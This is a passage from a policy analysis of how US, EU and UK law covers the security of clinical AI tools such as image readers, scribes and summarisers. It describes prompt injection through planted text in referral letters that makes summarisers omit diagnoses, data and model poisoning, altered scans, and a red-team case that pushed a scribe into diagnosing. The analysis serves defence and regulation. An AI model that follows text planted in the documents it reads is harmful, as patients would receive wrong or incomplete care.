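Vendors are better placed than hospitals to build many defences, such as limits on which actions a model's answer can trigger. US federal law requires some of this work, but only for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether most new devices can be sold, reviews their security as part of their safety. Most AI scribes and record summarisers seem to fall outside these rules, though they are among the tools most exposed to prompt injection.

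### What the statute requires

Congress added section 524B to the main US law on drugs and devices in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. It applies to cyber devices, meaning medical devices with software that can connect to the internet and may be vulnerable to cyber threats. Under the binding text, in the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, a company that applies to sell a cyber device must:

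- give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure, in which the manufacturer works with whoever found a flaw to make it public safely
- run processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and make updates and patches available
- give the FDA an SBOM that covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software.

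The FDA reads "connect to the internet" broadly, to include any device with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or even a USB port, whether or not the manufacturer intended it to be connected. An AI image reader that runs on a hospital server or in the vendor's cloud easily qualifies.

### Statute and recommendation

The FDA has also published detailed guidance on device security. The September 2023 version replaced advice from 2014. The June 2025 version added a section on complying with section 524B, according to RAPS's *FDA replaces cybersecurity guidance for medical devices, again*. The current version, dated 3 February 2026, mainly replaces references to the FDA's old quality rules with references to new ones that took effect the day before (Al-Faruque's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (2026)). The FDA issued it under a procedure for minor changes (DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised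 cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026)). A manufacturer that followed the June 2025 version should therefore have little new security work to do.

Guidance doesn't bind manufacturers. The table separates what section 524B requires from what the FDA recommends.

| Stage | Required by section 524B | Recommended by the FDA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Processes that give reasonable assurance of security | A threat model and a security risk assessment separate from the safety one |
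| Testing | No particular test | Malformed-input tests, attempted break-ins and scans for known flaws |
| Application to sell | Vulnerability plan and SBOM | Test reports, and the date when support for each software component ends |
| After sale | Patches on a justified regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical flaws | Records of how long patches take to reach devices, and regular retesting |
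| Information for hospitals | No specific duty | An SBOM, a list of network connections and expected end-of-support dates |

The last row matters most to a hospital. Section 524B requires the manufacturer to give the SBOM to the FDA, but not to its customers. When a flaw like the one in Java appears, a hospital has the SBOM only if the manufacturer followed the recommendation or a contract required it.

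Manufacturers still have good reason to follow the recommendations. The FDA's binding quality rules require every maker of software devices to manage risks during design. The FDA also uses the recommended documents to judge whether a device is secure enough to sell. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) advises companies to check their practices against the guidance even though it is non-binding.

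### One device from design to use

Suppose a company develops software that reads CT scans from a hospital's image archive and marks possible lung tumours.

The company starts with a threat model, an account of who might attack the system, where and how. The FDA recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, block or replay data on it. Mirsky and colleagues altered real scans with this kind of access, so a company that follows the advice has to plan for their attack. If a hospital's scanner can't sign its images, the company could warn the hospital about the risk and ask it to isolate the connection. The FDA calls this risk transfer and accepts it only when the company has assessed the risk and explained it to users.

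The company also has to decide how serious each threat is. The FDA recommends asking how easily someone could exploit a flaw, because past incidents can't show how likely an attack is. The lack of known attacks on clinical AI tools is therefore no reason to leave such attacks out of the assessment. The company should also consider attacks that could harm many patients at once, such as a tampered update that stops the software from marking tumours at every hospital that uses it.

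Next the company tests the product. In fuzz testing, it feeds the product malformed or unexpected data, and in penetration testing, specialists try to break in. The FDA asks how independent the testers were from the developers, and it asks for the original report if an outside firm did the work. It also recommends repeating security tests after sale, for example once a year. The FDA receives the test reports but does not include them in the information it suggests giving users, so a hospital that wants to see them has to ask.

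The company then applies to sell the product, probably through the 510(k) route, which requires it to show that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Since 1 October 2023, section 524B has been part of the checklist that the FDA uses to decide whether to accept an application for review (Won and Shapiro (2023), in *It's the Law Now*). During the review, the FDA may ask for more evidence. Its example is nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption to withstand a newly discovered threat. If the extra data were inadequate, the FDA would probably find the product not equivalent, and the company couldn't sell it by that route.

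Once the product is on sale, the company must make patches available, but the statute sets no deadline in days. The company proposes and justifies a regular patch cycle, and the FDA expects a shorter one where the risk is higher. Critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks need a patch as soon as possible. Failing to provide patches is a prohibited act under federal law. The company's duty ends when the patch is available, so the hospital still has to find time to install and check it.

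### Reporting harm

Manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. They must report harm that a device may have contributed to, even without proof that an attacker was involved.

Reporting to the FDA depends on someone connecting the harm to the device. If an intruder erased a tumour from a scan and both the software and the radiologist missed it, the hospital would probably see an ordinary delayed diagnosis and have no reason to tell the manufacturer. Reports are therefore more likely to reveal a device that stops working than one that gives plausible but wrong answers.

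### The draft guidance on AI

The February 2026 security guidance mentions AI once, to explain that the general security objectives also apply to devices containing it. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives more detail, but it is a draft, published for comment on 7 January 2025 and marked "Not for Implementation". Early in 2026 the FDA put the final version on its B-list, the lower-priority half of its publishing plans, and it appears not to have finalised it by mid-2026. The draft refers readers to the 2023 security guidance, which the FDA has since replaced twice.

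The draft lists seven kinds of risk that an attacker could cause or worsen. They are data poisoning, model evasion (altering an input to make the model classify it wrongly), copying a model or extracting details from it, leaks of training or patient data, overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely to handle new ones), bias, and a gradual decline in performance.

The list doesn't include prompt injection. Text planted in a scan could count as model evasion, since it is an altered input that leads to a wrong answer. But the draft describes evasion in terms of wrong classifications, which fits an image reader better than a summariser that leaves out a diagnosis.

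The suggested tests and controls have the same limits. The draft asks for fuzz testing and penetration testing at minimum. Fuzz testing looks for failures on malformed data, so it is unlikely to catch a sentence planted in a referral letter, which is ordinary English in an ordinary file. Penetration testing could find prompt injection, but only if the testers try it. Against evasion, the draft suggests checking that data fits expected patterns, but a false diagnosis written like a colleague's note would fit them. Against poisoning, it suggests cryptographic hashes, which can show that data has changed but not that the original was correct. The FDA's 2026 guidance warns that cryptographic checks "do not verify data validity".

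The draft would be more useful against poisoning that happened before a company received the model. It asks companies that build on a pre-trained model to identify the training dataset and explain how they obtained the model. A company that fine-tunes an openly documented image model may be able to answer, but one that uses a commercial LLM through an online service often couldn't identify the dataset, because the developer does not publish its training data.

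The draft is not in force, but it already affects companies. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the FDA's questions about AI security, including data poisoning, have increased dramatically since the agency published the draft and recognised an industry report on the subject. Some questions concern products whose only connection is a USB port. Hogan Lovells advises device companies, so it sees many applications, but it also benefits if clients think the process is difficult.

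The draft also recommends monitoring a device's performance after sale, partly because users may not notice a decline in a highly automated process. A company can include a monitoring plan in its application, but the FDA generally doesn't require one for a 510(k). The FDA may require one for a new type of device or as a condition of approval for a high-risk device. Monitoring is therefore optional for most AI devices, even though it is the check most likely to expose slow poisoning.

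### Updates agreed in advance

A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a significant change to a device, which is awkward for AI models because they become outdated quickly. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain changes in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes and the performance they must achieve, and can then make them without a new application for each one. The device must remain safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

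The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. The guidance covers the content of a plan, the labelling and quality duties that apply, and the changes that still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

A plan could speed up defences against manipulation. The CT company could agree to retrain its model regularly on newly discovered kinds of altered scan, provided the model still found a set percentage of tumours in a fixed test. But a new type of attack may need an unforeseen change, which could still require an application.

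Attackers can also poison the data used for retraining. Since poisoned models can score well on standard tests, a plan that requires only good average accuracy could let a corrupted update through without a new FDA review. The plan should also require tests for manipulation and a record of where each new batch of data came from.

The February 2026 security guidance has a related weakness. When a manufacturer does apply to change a device, the FDA asks for less security information if the change is unlikely to affect security, such as a new algorithm that doesn't alter the software's structure or connections. That is sensible for conventional software, but replacing one LLM with another could also fit this description, and two models can differ greatly in how easily planted text misleads them. The FDA does say it will consider known security concerns for any type of change, so a reviewer who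 notices the problem can still ask about it.

### Flaws with no patch

An SBOM works well for a flaw in a named component, such as Java. The statute requires the list to cover software components but does not mention models or training data. If a manufacturer also listed the model's name and version, a hospital could check whether it was using a model known to be poisoned, but the list would not reveal the poisoning. It would help even less with prompt injection, because every LLM is vulnerable to some degree.

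Patching duties also fit model behaviour poorly. The FDA defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness, which is broad enough to include a model's tendency to follow planted text. But it describes a patch as a change to device code, which clearly covers a new filter or a fixed drug list. Retraining changes a model's numerical weights, and the FDA does not explain in its guidance whether that counts as changing code.

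A more basic problem is that no available patch removes the weakness. A persistent attacker sometimes got past even the best defence that Sakib and colleagues tested. A vendor could improve its filter every month and still have the same flaw, so the FDA's suggested measure of progress, the percentage of identified vulnerabilities that the manufacturer has patched, would mean little.

Two other duties in section 524B suit these flaws better. One requires reasonable assurance that the whole device is secure, not just its code. The other concerns uncontrolled risks, which the FDA defines as unacceptable risks of patient harm that remain because protections are inadequate. A vendor can therefore control the risk by restricting what happens to the model's answer, even if it can't fix the model. Kearns's results suggest that such restrictions would be more convincing for an agent that orders drugs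 than for one that writes reports.

Coordinated disclosure also works for model behaviour, because a researcher can report a successful manipulation whether or not a patch exists. A company must plan for such reports before it sells a new cyber device, which should reduce the kind of confusion Mindgard encountered at Doctronic and Heidi.

### Software that is not a device

None of these duties applies to software outside the legal definition of a device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed some decision support software from that definition. To qualify, software must meet four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) set out in part:

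1. It does not process medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as a patient's notes or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or makes recommendations to one.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

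The FDA revised its interpretation on 6 January 2026. Previously, software had to offer a list of treatment options to stay outside the device definition, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The change is an enforcement decision and did not alter the statute, so a later administration could reverse it.

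The FDA's requirements before and after sale do not apply to software outside the device definition (Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026)). Its vendor does not have to give the FDA an SBOM, a vulnerability plan or reports of injuries. The table shows how the conditions apply to the kinds of tool hospitals use. Its entries are interpretations, because the result depends on what each product is for.

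| Tool | Likely position | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image reader | Device | It analyses medical images |
| Risk score | Varies | Predicting long-term heart risk from established data can be outside, but predicting an imminent event is inside |
| Ambient scribe | Probably outside | It drafts a record and makes no recommendation |
| Record summariser | Probably outside | A clinician can check the summary against the notes |
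| Patient chatbot | Device if its purpose is medical | The exclusion covers only support for professionals |
| Agent | Varies | One that orders a drug itself does more than recommend it |

The risk score examples come from Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. On patient chatbots, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers that meets the device definition.

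The rules are less clear on AI scribes. The closest example in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) is software that drafts a summary from a radiologist's findings. That software works from a doctor's conclusions, whereas software that reads the scan itself is a device. A scribe that only writes up a consultation seems even less likely to count as a device. If it began suggesting diagnoses, it would have to meet the four conditions to avoid being regulated as one.

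Whether software counts as a device depends mainly on what the vendor intends it to do, but others can make it do something else, as Mindgard did when it got Heidi to give a diagnosis. In its security guidance, the FDA warns that someone could hack a non-device function into performing a device function and harm patients. But that advice is for manufacturers whose device includes or connects to such a function, so nobody has to follow it for a scribe sold on its own.

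The fourth condition also relies on the clinician as a safeguard. It requires that the software let a professional check its reasoning, not that professionals do so or notice errors. The experiments on human approval suggest that clinicians often miss errors.

### General chatbots, hospital-built tools and older devices

A general chatbot usually falls outside the device rules, even when a doctor asks it about a patient, because its developer does not sell it for diagnosis or treatment. If a manufacturer builds a device on the chatbot's underlying model, the manufacturer becomes responsible for the model as a third-party component. The FDA's quality rules require manufacturers to control their suppliers, and the FDA recommends a plan for replacing third-party software that loses support. The model's developer has no direct duty under section 524B unless it applies to the FDA to sell a device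 of its own.

The duties in section 524B begin when someone submits an application to sell a device. A hospital that builds a summariser for its own wards normally submits nothing, so it does not have to give the FDA an SBOM or vulnerability plan, even though the tool might meet the definition of a device. If the hospital did apply, perhaps to sell the tool to others, it would have the same duties as any company, because the section does not exempt hospitals.

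Section 524B does not cover most equipment already on the wards. The manufacturer of a patient monitor that the FDA cleared in 2012, for example, has no duties under the section unless it makes a change that needs a new application. Manufacturers of older devices must still report injuries and follow the quality rules. Congress also preserved the FDA's authority over the safety of devices it had already cleared, including their security. The FDA can act on a dangerous old monitor, as it did when it warned hospitals about the Contec CMS8000, but section 524B does not guarantee the hospital a patch.

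### Whether to extend the rules

Supporters of the present boundary have a good legal argument, because Congress decided in 2016 that some decision support software is not a device, and the FDA can't regulate it as one. Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute and held back useful tools, according to Covington. The FDA described its January 2026 changes as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026, *What FDA Guidance Means For Future Of Health Software*). The next day, it withdrew guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices (JD Supra, *"Deregulation" on the Menu*).

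Light regulation may also help security, because models have become much better at resisting planted commands within months. If vendors needed FDA permission to change the model in any scribe, some hospitals would use weaker models for longer. Change control plans would reduce the delay, but writing one takes time and expertise that a small vendor may lack.

The first argument for extending the rules is that hospitals are already exposed to manipulation. Most US hospitals use ambient scribes, and summarisers read letters that outsiders can write. Many older image readers face the strictest rules even though they cannot follow planted instructions. The FDA also receives no mandatory reports of harm from software outside the device definition, so a pattern of injuries could take much longer to detect. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) notes that the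 FDA issued the January 2026 changes without first asking for public comment.

Reviewing every scribe before sale would probably not be worthwhile, because the models change every few months and a review would soon be out of date. That objection is much weaker for duties that apply after sale. The law could require vendors of all clinical AI tools to accept reports of flaws, tell hospitals which model they use and report serious harm. These duties would not delay updates, and they would produce evidence that the current debate lacks, because nobody can say how often these tools fail or whether anyone has attacked one. Congress would probably have to create the duties, since section 524B covers only devices and only companies that apply to sell them.

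## How European and British rules treat security and AI

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation already controls whether a company can sell its lung-tumour software, and the AI Act will add security requirements written for AI. The network security directive NIS2 applies to the hospital that installs the software. Britain has separate device rules and is rewriting its cybersecurity law.

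### Security in EU device law

The Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Its Annex I lists requirements that every device must meet, and three of them bear directly on security. The manufacturer must:

- develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management, "including information security"
- set out the minimum network and IT security measures that the software needs to run as intended
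- protect the device, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop it from working as intended.

Manufacturers must also state the minimum security measures in the instructions for use, which gives European hospitals a legal right to information that section 524B, the US statute on device security, does not guarantee.

The rule on unauthorised access fits an intruder who alters scans on the hospital's network, but it fits a forged referral letter poorly because the letter's writer never gains access to the software. The state-of-the-art rule is more promising, because once careful vendors routinely test for planted text, a vendor that skips the test will struggle to argue that it met the standard.

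The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national regulators agree on how to interpret the regulation, explained these requirements in its cybersecurity guidance, MDCG 2019-16. The guidance recommends layered defences, a security risk assessment linked to the safety risk assessment, and tests such as attempted break-ins. Manufacturers should also consider how attackers could exploit foreseeable misuse, according to the guidance. It is not binding, and regulators last revised it in 2020, before hospitals began using LLMs.

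In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products. EU law has no equivalent of the four conditions that exclude some decision support software from the US rules, so a tool that is unregulated in the US may need a certificate in the EU. A scribe that only writes up a consultation is probably outside both sets of rules.

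### What Article 15 requires

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI devices that need a notified body's approval and software for emergency patient triage, which the Act lists separately.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life, and to resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. It then lists attacks specific to AI. Where appropriate, the vendor must take measures against:

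- manipulation of the training data (data poisoning)
- manipulation of pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model.

Model poisoning would cover a corrupted open model that a vendor downloaded and built on. Inputs designed to cause errors would include the scans that Mirsky and colleagues altered. Article 15 does not mention prompt injection, but a sentence planted to make a summariser omit a cancer is also an input designed to cause errors. Article 15's wording fits a summariser better than the FDA's draft guidance does.

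Nobody has yet settled how much resistance to manipulation is enough. Vendors that follow harmonised technical standards are presumed to comply with the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. A vendor whose filter stops nine in ten planted letters therefore has no official standard for judging whether that is sufficient.

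### What the hospital must do

The AI Act calls the vendor the "provider" and the hospital the "deployer". Under Article 26, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must:

- follow the instructions for use
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that normal use may put people at risk, stop using it and promptly tell the vendor and the authorities
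- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them.

The duty to stop and report would be useful after a suspected manipulation because it doesn't require proof of an attack. The legal minimum of six months of logs may be too little. Abtahi estimates that data poisoning would commonly take at least that long to detect, so a hospital that kept only the minimum could delete the evidence before anyone knew to look for it.

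Oversight by competent staff is a limited safeguard, because physicians often missed errors in experiments. The Act also requires hospitals to support their staff's understanding of AI. This duty already applies and covers AI scribes as well as devices, but a 2026 amendment clarified that hospitals need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### The dates that now apply

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first rules for high-risk AI were due to apply. It postponed those rules because standards and national authorities were not ready.

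| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed uses, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A triage tool that is also a medical device could fall under both rows. Under the Omnibus, such a tool follows the approval procedure for devices, but the Omnibus has no rule for choosing between the two dates, so a careful vendor would prepare for the earlier one.

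Many existing products will be exempt for longer. If a vendor puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. This exemption also covers later copies of the same model, and it applies to hospitals as well as vendors. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For other systems, the exemption gives vendors a reason to avoid substantial improvements, even though an old model may be much easier to manipulate than a new one.

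The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will relax the AI Act for products whose own rules give equal protection. It can relax Article 15 but not Article 26. The Commission would struggle to justify dropping Article 15's list of attacks for medical devices, since Annex I of the device regulation never mentions training data.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only given itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Hospitals have a different reason to regret the delay, because they already use the tools.

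### The proposal to take devices out of the Act

The European Commission's proposal COM(2025) 1023, dated 16 December 2025, would simplify the device rules and change how the AI Act applies to devices. It followed an evaluation of the device rules that began in 2024, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*.

The AI Act sorts regulated products into two lists. High-risk products in Section A, which includes medical devices, must meet the Act's requirements directly. Almost none of the Act applies to those in Section B until lawmakers write similar requirements into the product's own rules. The Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, described this as exempting them from most of the Act and argued that complying with both the Act and the device rules would add complexity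 and delay products.

Parliament tried to make the same move sooner, through the Omnibus. Members voted for it by a large majority on 26 March 2026, Medical Device Network reported. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted both laws to keep applying, and its position prevailed, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. The final Omnibus moved only machinery to Section B.

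The December 2025 proposal is still pending, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected the overlap to be settled mainly through it. Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the original, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Council would still have to agree.

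A single set of rules for each device makes sense if it includes the protections in Article 15. For machinery, the Omnibus ordered the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the sector's own rules, to apply by August 2028. But that order covers the manufacturer's duties, not those in Article 26. If lawmakers treated medical devices the same way, hospitals might no longer have to stop using a suspect tool and report it, unless the device rules required them to. Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation in Dresden, told Medical Device Network that he welcomed putting the AI requirements into device law but said it was unclear when or whether this would happen.

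### NIS2 and the hospital action plan

The EU's NIS2 directive requires hospitals with about 50 or more staff to manage cyber risks across their whole network, whatever software they run. They must keep backups, plan how to continue care during an attack, control access, handle vulnerabilities and train staff. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be held liable for breaches of the rules. EU countries had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully done so.

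The NIS2 directive's definition of an incident includes damage to the integrity of data, so manipulation of an AI tool can count even if it causes no outage. A hospital that discovered planted text had altered its AI summaries would probably have to report this if the effects could be serious. It would have to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

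Hospitals must also consider the weaknesses of their direct suppliers. These include the AI vendor but usually not the company whose model the vendor uses, and a hospital may know little about that company.

The Commission's action plan for hospital cybersecurity, published on 15 January 2025, offers help but creates no new duties. It proposed a support centre for hospitals at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an early warning service, a rapid response service and vouchers to help smaller hospitals pay for security. Its first results were a public consultation in the spring of 2025 and a €30 million share of a funding call that June to help hospitals detect and respond to attacks, especially ransomware. There appears to be no published measure of whether the plan has made hospitals safer.

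The Dresden review that EKFZ for Digital Health summarised recommends central security units that detect AI incidents across institutions and coordinate the response. An EU-wide warning service could do this. One hospital might dismiss a strange recommendation from an AI tool, but it would look suspicious if ten hospitals using the same tool reported it.

### Britain

Northern Ireland follows EU device law. In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are still based on older EU directives. The directives require manufacturers to validate software according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management, but lack the later EU regulation's reference to information security.

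The UK has no separate AI law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI as a medical device when its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The agency has been working on reforms for software and AI since 2021, and in 2024 it opened the AI Airlock, a programme for testing difficult products under supervision. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stronger duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents. Great Britain also accepts devices approved in the EU, so British hospitals could benefit if Article 15 makes those products more secure.

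NHS England's April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes has a broader definition of a medical device than US regulators use. It treats plain transcription for record-keeping as unlikely to be a medical device, but says a product that uses generative AI to summarise consultations probably is one. The guidance expects such products to be in at least the lowest device class, and it asks hospitals for a clinical safety assessment, a data protection assessment and security checks. Manufacturers in the lowest class normally declare their own compliance, so registration gives the MHRA a company to hold responsible but no independent evidence that the scribe resists manipulation.

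Britain's 2018 cyber law already covers NHS trusts. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend it to more of their suppliers, whose weakness the attack on Synnovis exposed. The government told the Lords in July 2026, in a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, that the bill would cover large data centres, as well as medium and large companies that manage other organisations' IT. A vendor that only sells an AI scribe would probably not be covered, though the data centre running its model might be.

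The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was not yet law in the autumn of 2026. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that it was reintroduced in May and reached the Lords in June. In August the government raised the possibility of banning essential services from buying from risky vendors, Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*. It then widened the test for reporting incidents and began considering powers to restrict AI systems that threaten national security, according to Howse (2026) in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.

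Lawmakers have also tried to make incident reports cover AI failures. In February 2026 the opposition's Ben Spencer proposed that reports identify new kinds of failure involving machine learning (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, 2026). On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Later regulations will set the details, so it is too early to tell whether a hospital would have to report a manipulated summary.

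### Whether binding law names manipulation of a model

| Law | Who must comply | AI attacks named | Start date for a new AI image reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US section 524B | Vendor | None | March 2023 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Vendor | None | May 2021 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Vendor | Data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause errors | August 2028, unless the law changes |
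| EU NIS2 | Hospital | None | When national law took effect |
| British device regulations | Vendor | None | Already in force |

Only the EU has named attacks such as data poisoning and model evasion in binding law, in Article 15 of the AI Act. The US FDA names both in draft guidance that isn't in force. Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices, so regulators on both sides of the Atlantic still have to rely on general security duties.

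General duties can achieve a lot. The FDA already questions companies about data poisoning without a statute that mentions it. Naming the attacks in a statute mainly prevents a vendor from arguing that its security duties don't cover them, and gives a notified body clear grounds to ask for evidence. It also makes the requirement harder for a later regulator to drop, since changing a statute takes longer than withdrawing guidance.

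Article 15 will not apply to most scribes, because they are not high-risk systems. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, excludes medical devices but covers most other software products. From December 2027, it will require vendors of those products to deal with vulnerabilities and supply security updates. It would probably cover a scribe installed on hospital computers, but might not cover one that runs entirely as an online service.

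## How security duties are divided between vendor and hospital

Most laws on device and hospital security bind one organisation at a time, but several organisations run different parts of a clinical AI tool, and none sees all of it. In the United States, contracts set many of their duties to one another.

### What each party controls and can see

Five parties affect the summary that a specialist reads before a bowel clinic appointment.

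The model developer trains the model and decides when to change or retire it. The developer can test the model's resistance to planted commands on a larger scale than any hospital could. But it knows nothing about the patient beyond what each request contains, and it may delete requests soon after answering them.

The vendor writes the standing instructions, chooses the reference documents and builds the checks on the model's answer. If it keeps logs, it has the exact text that the model received. It also serves many hospitals, so it is in the best position to notice the same odd sentence in letters to several of them.

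The tool connects to the EHR company's system, which enforces the permissions of the tool's account and records which charts the account opened or changed. A hospital that buys its AI tool from its EHR company therefore loses an independent record of what the tool did.

The hospital decides which tools to buy, what they may read and write, and who can edit local protocols. It also learns what happens to patients. Clinicians are the people most likely to notice that a summary doesn't fit the patient, but they usually can't see the tool's instructions or which version of the model wrote the summary.

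| Task | Model developer | Vendor | EHR company | Hospital and clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data provenance | Knows its training data, rarely discloses all of it | Knows its fine-tuning data and document library | Can record where each imported document came from | Control local protocols |
| Testing | Tests the general model | Tests the finished product | Tests the connection | Test with their own kinds of letters and cases |
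| Access limits | None inside the hospital | Decides which actions the tool can attempt | Enforces the account's permissions | Choose the permissions |
| Updates | Releases and retires models | Decides when the product changes model | Can switch on new AI features in the EHR | Can test or delay updates if the contract allows |
| Monitoring | Sees patterns across many companies | Sees inputs and answers, if it keeps them | Sees what the account opened and changed | See the patient and the outcome |
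| Incident notice | Tells the vendor | Tells the hospital | Tells the hospital | Tell the vendor, regulators and patients |

Suppose the specialist opens the original letter and finds a sentence, aimed at an AI system, that made the summary leave out the man's anaemia. The hospital can disable the tool's account within minutes, but the vendor has to confirm what the model received and check whether other hospitals received similar letters. The developer may also have to confirm whether the model changed that week. If the vendor and developer have deleted their logs, the hospital may never know how many summaries were affected.

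### What HIPAA requires

The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its Security Rule applies to hospitals and their business associates, meaning companies that handle patient data for them. The vendor of a scribe or summariser is normally a business associate even if its product is not a medical device, so HIPAA covers many tools that fall outside the FDA's rules.

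The HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals and their business associates each to analyse the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the electronic patient data they hold, and to reduce those risks to a reasonable level. The rule dates from 2003 and doesn't mention AI. But because it covers integrity, a hospital whose AI summariser writes to the chart has good reason to include text planted to manipulate the tool in its analysis.

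The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rule, often after an obvious attack. In June 2026, for example, HHS (2026) announced a settlement with the employee health plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts after a ransomware investigation. HHS is unlikely to investigate a manipulated summary that nobody notices.

A hospital must sign a business associate agreement with a vendor before the vendor receives patient data. The agreement limits how the vendor may use the data and requires it to protect the data and report security incidents. The vendor must obtain similar promises from its subcontractors, including a model developer that handles patient data. The hospital has no agreement with the developer, so it has to learn about problems with the model through the vendor.

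HIPAA also requires notice of a breach, meaning any access, use or disclosure of patient data that the rules don't permit and that compromises the data's security or privacy. A vendor must tell the hospital without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. The hospital then has up to 60 days to tell patients, so they could learn of the breach about four months after the vendor does.

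This definition leaves out the distinctive harm from a manipulated AI tool. A summary that omits a cancer exposes nobody's data, so it probably isn't a breach, and HIPAA would not require anyone to tell the patient. It may be a security incident, a broader category that includes unauthorised changes to information. The vendor must report security incidents to the hospital, but the rule sets no deadline in days. A vendor could also argue that no incident occurred, because the letter arrived through an authorised channel and nobody changed anything without permission. A hospital should use its contract to set a deadline and specify that this kind of manipulation counts as an incident.

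After the attack on Change Healthcare, hospitals and doctors' practices could not carry out even their ordinary duty to notify patients on their own, because only the company could work out whose data the criminals had taken. At the end of May 2024, more than three months after the attack, HHS confirmed that hospitals and practices could delegate the job to Change Healthcare. Letters to patients began going out that summer.

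Another federal rule will require organisations in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents to the government within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the rule's scope was still undecided, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). The rule will speed up reports to the government but not to patients.

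### The stalled plan to tighten the Security Rule

In January 2025 HHS proposed the first major update to the Security Rule in more than a decade, *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information*. The proposal would require, with few exceptions, encryption, multi-factor authentication, a written technology inventory, vulnerability scans every six months and a yearly penetration test. HHS said the inventory and risk analysis should cover AI software that handles patient data, which would push hospitals to find tools they had never listed.

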